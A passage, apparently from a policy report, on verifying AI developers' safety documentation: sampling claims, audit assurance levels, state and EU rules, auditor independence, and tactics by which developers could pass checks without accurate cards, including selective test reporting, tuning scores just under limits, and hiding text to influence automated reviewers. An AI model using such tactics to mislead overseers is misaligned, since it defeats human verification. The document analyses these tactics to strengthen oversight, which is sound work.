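| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

If one of the 59 claims were false, the result would be only slightly weaker. The reviewer could still rule out that about 8% or more of the claims are false.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The reviewer starts from a complete list of claims and chooses from it at random. If the developer chooses, the result means very little.
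- Every chosen claim gets a verdict. If the reviewer drops claims for which no record exists, the result covers only claims that have records.
- The checks are correct. If a check catches only 80% of false claims, a clean sample of 59 rules out a share of about 6.2% or more, not 5%.
- The result applies only to that document and version.

A reviewer who picks individual claims doesn't need the false ones to be spread evenly through the document. Picking a few whole pages would be riskier, because one badly written section might contain most of the errors.

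A clean sample can also miss the one error that matters. Suppose a card has 2,000 claims and the only false one is that a filter screens every reply. The reviewer's sample of 59 claims has only about a 3% chance (59/2,000) of including it. The statement that fewer than 5% of claims are false would still be correct, but it would not help a customer who relied on the filter.

The sensible solution is to check every claim that the safety conclusion depends on and sample the rest. Financial auditors do much the same when they examine every very large transaction and a sample of the small ones. Anthropic's numbered claims are a good start on a list of claims to check in full, though each rests on many smaller claims that a reviewer would also have to identify.

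Random samples are even worse for finding rare events. If each of Anthropic's four security incidents appeared in only one of its 481 million transcripts, a reviewer would have to read about 253 million random transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The reviewer needs a targeted search to find events like these, and then has to ask what the search could have missed.

### What do audit proposals and laws require?

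METR's October review covered one section of one report, under an agreement between two organizations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose making outside checks routine. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and examine the company as a whole, including its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions. Such audits would be suited to checking claims such as "the safety team approved the release", which testing a model can't settle.

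They define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can show:

| Level | What it offers | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | A starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on company statements, and a wider view of the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
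| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and a fuller range of systems and risks | Not yet feasible; run pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; run pilots later |

METR's October review probably wouldn't rank above AAL-1, because it relied on a document that Anthropic wrote. Readers therefore need to know what a reviewer saw before they can judge a report that it "agreed" with a company. The AAL scale also implies that no current audit, even a favorable one, can rule out serious deception.

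California's SB 53 makes large developers follow and report on their own frameworks, but doesn't require them to hire an auditor. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the thinking behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get powers to verify what they disclose. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

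The level of detail in a company's safety framework affects what auditors can verify. Even an auditor with every record can't determine whether the company took "appropriate" steps if nobody has defined the word.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A yearly audit can establish whether a company generally keeps accurate records and follows its own rules, but it could easily miss a problem with one release because releases can be much less than a year apart. Anthropic, for example, published the cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 within three months of each other.

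Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors of Larkspur 2, for example, could state that their findings apply only while the filter is on. Brundage and colleagues also want new releases and serious incidents to trigger extra reviews between the yearly ones.

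The European Union relies on a regulator rather than a private auditor. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a model report for each model that poses "systemic risk", normally before release. The public may see only a summary of this report. The full version must justify the decision to release the model, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, explain how the company ran and scored its tests, and include any available reports from independent evaluators.

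The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These would let an official check whether a test resembled its description, which readers of a system card usually can't do. But if all five transcripts look fine, the official can rule out only a problem that affects about 45% or more of the test's transcripts. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and should do so for important tests.

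Signing the Code is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act separately allows the European Commission to demand documents and evaluate models itself.

### Confidentiality, cost and independence

Developers have good reasons to keep some records private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the developer's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. The developer's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public a redacted version.

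A reviewer's confirmation is much more useful for some claims than others. If a reviewer confirms that a filter was on during a test, readers learn nearly everything they need without seeing the settings. But readers told that a reviewer agrees catastrophic risk is "low" still don't know how the reviewer weighed the evidence or whether they would reach the same conclusion. METR acknowledged that its November redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

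Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection that companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, and that nobody can develop good safety standards from private judgments. This is a strong argument against treating an audit as proof that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against auditing factual claims that there is a clear way to check, such as which version of a model a company tested.

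Inside reviews also take a lot of skilled time. If each claim took two hours to check against the records, one person would need about three weeks for 59 claims and about two years for all 2,000 claims in a long card. Sampling keeps the first part of the work manageable, but the claims that matter most are often the slowest to check. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

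Independence is probably the hardest problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

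A month after that criticism, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access similar to its own staff's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto what they publish, although it can still require some redactions. This removes one serious weakness of the arrangement for the October review, but it doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority, because Anthropic could still end the access.

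METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it is willing to criticize the company. They can't show whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher, and such a reviewer might also have understood less of what it saw.

Brundage and colleagues propose rules like those for financial auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would audit the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have both experience of auditing and an interest in more of it.

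People with the necessary expertise also change employers within a small field. Carnegie's report discloses that, by the time it was published, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. If Illinois wants auditors with no such connections by 2028, it may have trouble finding enough qualified people.

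## How could a developer pass these checks without accurate documentation?

Most of these checks measure something narrower than accuracy, such as whether a section contains text or whether two numbers agree, so a developer can pass them and still tell readers very little. The table lists seven ways to do this. "Observed" means public evidence shows a developer doing it, "alleged" means critics have accused a developer of it, and "predicted" means it would probably work but has no well-documented case in AI safety documentation. Even an observed case doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead.

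| Tactic | Check it could defeat | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording copied text | Comparing a card with older cards | Predicted |
| Adding detail that nobody can verify | Counting filled sections or specific terms | Predicted |
| Making claims too vague to contradict | Looking for contradictions and broken promises | Alleged |
| Narrowing the scope of a rule | Comparing a card with the safety framework | Alleged |
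| Putting binding duties in a thinner document | Auditing compliance with the legal framework | Alleged |
| Reporting only favorable tests | Rerunning the published tests | Observed on a leaderboard, predicted for safety tests |
| Tuning a model to land just inside a limit | Comparing a score with a threshold | Predicted |

A developer could also hide text in a document to influence an automatic reviewer.

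### How companies write for automatic readers

Few people check AI developers' documents automatically yet, so there is little direct evidence of how developers respond. Public companies have had much longer to adapt, since investment funds have used software to read their reports for about two decades.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, studied 359,819 annual and quarterly reports that companies filed in the US between 2003 and 2016. Using the regulator's download log, they counted a download as a machine's if it was labeled as a web crawler request in the log or came from an internet address that downloaded reports from more than 50 companies that day. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, or from 39% to 78% of all downloads. Half of the ten heaviest users were hedge funds that rely on computer models, such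 as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

The group estimated how many machine readers a company could expect by averaging the number its reports had over the previous four quarters. Companies that could expect more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process, for example by making tables easier to separate from the text, which is harmless and probably helpful.

The companies also changed their wording. In 2011, finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial reports, and it came into wide use in trading programs. An older list from Harvard covered negative words in general, including many, such as "liability", that are routine in finance. If companies were writing for programs, they should have started to avoid the words on the new list after 2011, but not those on the old one.

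The results fit this prediction. After 2011, each standard deviation of extra machine downloads was associated with a further drop of about 0.1 listed words per 100, or about 30 words in a 30,000-word report. The average was 1.63 per 100. Use of the Harvard words didn't fall, and in one version of the analysis it rose, perhaps because managers replaced listed words with Harvard ones. Across all companies, the listed words that became much rarer included "restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "late".

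It is harder to show that machine readers caused the change. Funds choose which reports to download, and a download doesn't prove that a program analyzed the text or that the company's managers knew about the download. The word list had also circulated online since 2009, so any effect may have begun before 2011. Some evidence does support a causal effect. Companies with the most and the fewest machine readers followed similar trends until 2011 and diverged afterward. The results also held when the researchers accounted for real bad news, such as restatements and forced CEO departures. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, companies whose investors had more AI expertise cut back on sentences that a financial version of the model rates as negative.

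Cao and colleagues didn't measure whether the reports became less accurate. A company that says sales "went down" instead of "declined" changes its score without misleading anyone. The word count did become less useful for predicting share prices after 2011, although this often happens to trading signals once researchers publish them.

Numbers may be harder to manipulate than tone. Cao, Liang and Moon (2023), in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of downloads made by machines was associated with a 10% lower predicted risk that a company would have to restate its accounts. Actual misstatements were also less common, though the count excludes any that nobody caught. The researchers explain this by noting that financial figures are easier to verify than style. If so, automatic checks on system cards should discourage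 false numbers more than slanted descriptions, which is a good reason to ask developers for numbers.

### Changing the words

A developer could pass most checks for copied text by rewording an outdated claim without correcting it. Developers also reword text for good reasons, such as to make it clearer or to record that they have rechecked it.

One countermeasure is to require each safety claim to cite the test run behind it, with the date and model version. A paraphrase of an old claim would then cite an old run. This takes careful record-keeping, and some claims, such as those about intended users, aren't based on tests. A developer could also cite a recent run that doesn't support the claim, so someone has to read the log to check that it does.

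A developer could satisfy a completeness survey and raise its specificity score by adding details that outsiders cannot verify. "Fourteen specialists spent 2,300 hours testing the filter" scores higher than "we tested the filter thoroughly", even if the writer made up both numbers. Language models sometimes produce made-up details when they write model cards, but no developer is known to have added them deliberately to pass a check. Most unverifiable details are probably true, since much of a developer's work is private and outsiders cannot check it.

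Unannounced spot checks would make inventing details riskier. On the day a card comes out, a reviewer could pick ten details and ask for the supporting records by the next day, which leaves little time to fabricate them. The developer would need to give outsiders access and keep staff available during a busy week. The check would fail if the developer could refuse awkward requests. It could also be unfair, because a real record may take more than a day to find.

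Vague wording is the easiest way to avoid contradictions. Larkspur's card wrongly states that a filter screens every reply, but "we use several layers of protection" could be true with the filter on or off. Safety frameworks contain many phrases like this, which critics sometimes see as a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for abandoning many earlier commitments in the third version of its policy.

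In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of that version, gives an innocent explanation for vague commitments. He argues that AI changes so fast that a precise commitment can force a company into work that does little for safety, and that staff who consider a rule unreasonable may try to meet its letter rather than its spirit. In his experience, policies that look frustratingly vague to outsiders can still have a large effect inside a company.

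A committed tone is weak evidence of a specific promise, though. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) used language models to analyze the climate reporting of 828 American companies. Reports that emphasized risk often contained explicit commitments too, but numerical targets, such as net-zero pledges, had little connection with tone.

Regulators could require specifics, such as the number of attempts behind every score and the result that would trigger each safeguard. This would make documents longer and possibly less readable. *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality with a Multidimensional Text Analysis* (2026) found a trade-off between volume and readability after a Japanese reform of risk reporting. A developer could also comply by choosing a number it knows it can meet.

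### Changing the rules

A company can read a rule narrowly once it knows that a model would otherwise break it. Critics accuse OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex and xAI with its coding model. Both companies argued that their rules didn't apply, but the critics can't show that this was evasion. The rules may simply have had gaps, because people wrote them before the models existed.

Companies could publish their exceptions and interpretations before they see the test results. They would have to think through unlikely cases in advance and might have to delay a release when a new one came up. This would fail if they wrote very broad exceptions.

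Publishing each new version of a framework with the changes marked also helps. Anthropic does this for versions 3.1 to 3.3 of its policy, but its list shows no marked copy for version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. That version was a thorough rewrite, so a marked copy might have been nearly unreadable. Even in a marked copy, an important change can be hard to spot among dozens of trivial ones.

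Gallagher accuses Anthropic of moving binding duties into a thinner document. Anthropic, however, writes that its legal framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, explains its approach to reducing these risks, and largely reflects practices it has followed for years. Any company has a reason to keep its legal document short, since developers would have to answer for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties", as Anthropic pointed out when it endorsed SB 53.

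One remedy is for someone other than the developer to set the documentation's minimum contents. Gallagher compares this with American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. An outside board could lock in a test that soon becomes useless. It would also depend on experts from the companies it writes rules for, who might steer it toward rules their employers already meet.

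### Choosing the tests

Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena are a documented case of testing many versions where the rules allowed a company to publish only its best result. The same approach could make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a developer has ten tests for a dangerous ability, and each detects it 80% of the time. If the tests' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one test misses the ability is:

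1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

On average, eight of the ten tests would give the right warning, but 89% of the time the developer would have at least one reassuring result to publish. An outsider who reran the published test might well get the same result and conclude that the card was accurate.

Developers drop some results for good reasons, since early tests often turn out to be broken. To show that it isn't hiding bad results, a developer could register its planned tests with an outside body before running them, then report every result or explain why it is missing. This adds paperwork and might discourage staff from trying new tests. A developer could still run the tests privately first and register only those that went well, unless reviewers could see the logs of every run.

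No public evidence shows that a developer has tuned a model to land just inside a safety limit. xAI reported a score of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking against a limit of 50%, which is consistent with such tuning. But a company that honestly trains its models to lie less will also sometimes produce one that scores 49%, so a single result isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Tuning would be a more convincing explanation if many developers' models clustered just below the same limit.

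A better rule would require the whole margin of error to be inside the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model would then need a measured rate of about 46.9% or less to meet a 50% limit. Some safe models would fail by chance, and a developer could still aim for 46.9%. An outside tester should therefore use new questions that the developer hasn't seen. Good questions are expensive to write, and they can leak. If the new questions closely resemble the published ones, a model tuned for the old test may also pass the new one.

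### The pressure to find that a model is safe

Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy shows how a strict rule can distort the evidence it depends on. One level of the policy required strong protection against jailbreaks that would help people make chemical or biological weapons. This requirement was ambitious but achievable, and he believes it produced better safeguards than Anthropic would otherwise have had.

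People generally understood the next level to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company almost as severely.

If Anthropic's testers found that a model had crossed the line, the company could therefore have suffered enormous damage, with little obvious benefit to the public if competitors carried on. Karnofsky felt pressure to declare that the models lacked dangerous capabilities and to judge that the safeguards were on track. He works for Anthropic and was defending a policy he had designed, so his view that the company made no unreasonable decisions isn't independent evidence. His description of the pressure is more convincing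 because it is unflattering to his employer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also lists this incentive among the justifications for the new policy.

This pressure can influence a company's conclusions more easily because the evidence about capabilities is often ambiguous. Anthropic switched on the lower level's protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When the evidence is this uncertain, a company can favor the convenient conclusion without writing anything false, and a checker would find nothing wrong with the system card.

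Karnofsky's solution was for Anthropic's new risk reports to describe the level of risk without triggering an automatic pause, which he expects will make honest reporting easier. He acknowledges that nothing in the new policy forces the reports to be good, and hopes outsiders will compare them with other companies' reports.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Another recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. He may be right, but people who had relied on the old promise still lost something when it changed.

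### Fines and the value of a release

California's fines are small compared with the money at stake in a release. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $20 billion, close to the rate that Gallagher gives for Anthropic in early 2026. Testing and documenting a model properly would delay its release by 30 days and cost the company 10% of its revenue in that period:

cost of delay = $20 billion × 30/365 × 0.10 ≈ $164 million

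If the company releases the model on time instead, it commits three violations of SB 53. Each has a 50% chance of leading to the maximum fine of $1 million:

expected penalty = 3 × 0.5 × $1 million = $1.5 million

The delay costs about 110 times as much as the expected penalty. Only the revenue and the maximum fine come from real figures, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the other inputs, which are assumptions. If the delay cost only 1% of revenue, it would still cost about 11 times as much as the expected penalty. Under the original assumptions, the maximum fine would have to be about $110 million per violation for the expected penalty to equal the cost of the delay.

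The calculation suggests that the fine alone won't deter a large company, but it doesn't show that breaking the law would be profitable. It uses revenue, which is larger than profit, and leaves out lawsuits, lost customers, angry employees and the harm an unsafe model might do, any of which could matter much more than a fine.

Larger penalties may discourage misleading wording as well as misleading numbers. Cao and colleagues found that companies in industries with high litigation risk cut fewer of the listed negative words after 2011, while companies about to raise money cut more. This fits the idea that companies weigh the benefits of favorable language against the legal risk.

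### Why penalizing contradictions rewards silence

If reviewers penalize only the mistakes they can find in the text, a developer can pass more easily by publishing fewer numbers. At Schmidt's error rate of 0.7%, a developer that cuts a card from 1,000 numbers to 100 can expect fewer than one mistake instead of seven, even if it is no more careful. If it also leaves out the number of attempts behind each score, nobody can use the GRIM test.

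PwC's *When AI becomes your most important reader* warns Australian companies that lenders, analysts and regulators now use language models to compare their reports, and that one inconsistent figure could lead the software to the wrong conclusion. A company that finds two conflicting figures can investigate which is right, but deleting one is quicker.

A small penalty for omissions would make publishing a required number a better option for a developer than leaving it out. If a developer loses 100 points for each wrong number and 0.7% of its numbers are wrong, it loses an average of 0.7 points per number published. A one-point penalty for each omission would exceed that loss, and reviewers could apply it reliably because a blank is easy to spot.

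Deducting one point for a missing number works when a developer leaves it out through carelessness, but not when reporting it would force the developer to delay a release. The developer will compare the penalty with the cost of the delay, and one point won't be enough to make it report the number. A developer could also fill the blank with boilerplate, so a person has to judge whether the answer counts. Someone has to decide which numbers to require, and developers need a way to withhold dangerous details, such as by showing them only to an independent reviewer.

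Reviewers should also judge mistakes less harshly when a developer finds and corrects them publicly. Otherwise they would punish Anthropic and OpenAI for listing their corrections. But a developer could then publish flattering errors at launch, when most people are reading, and correct them a few weeks later. Reviewers could guard against this by giving less credit for late corrections and by checking whether a developer's mistakes usually made its models look better.
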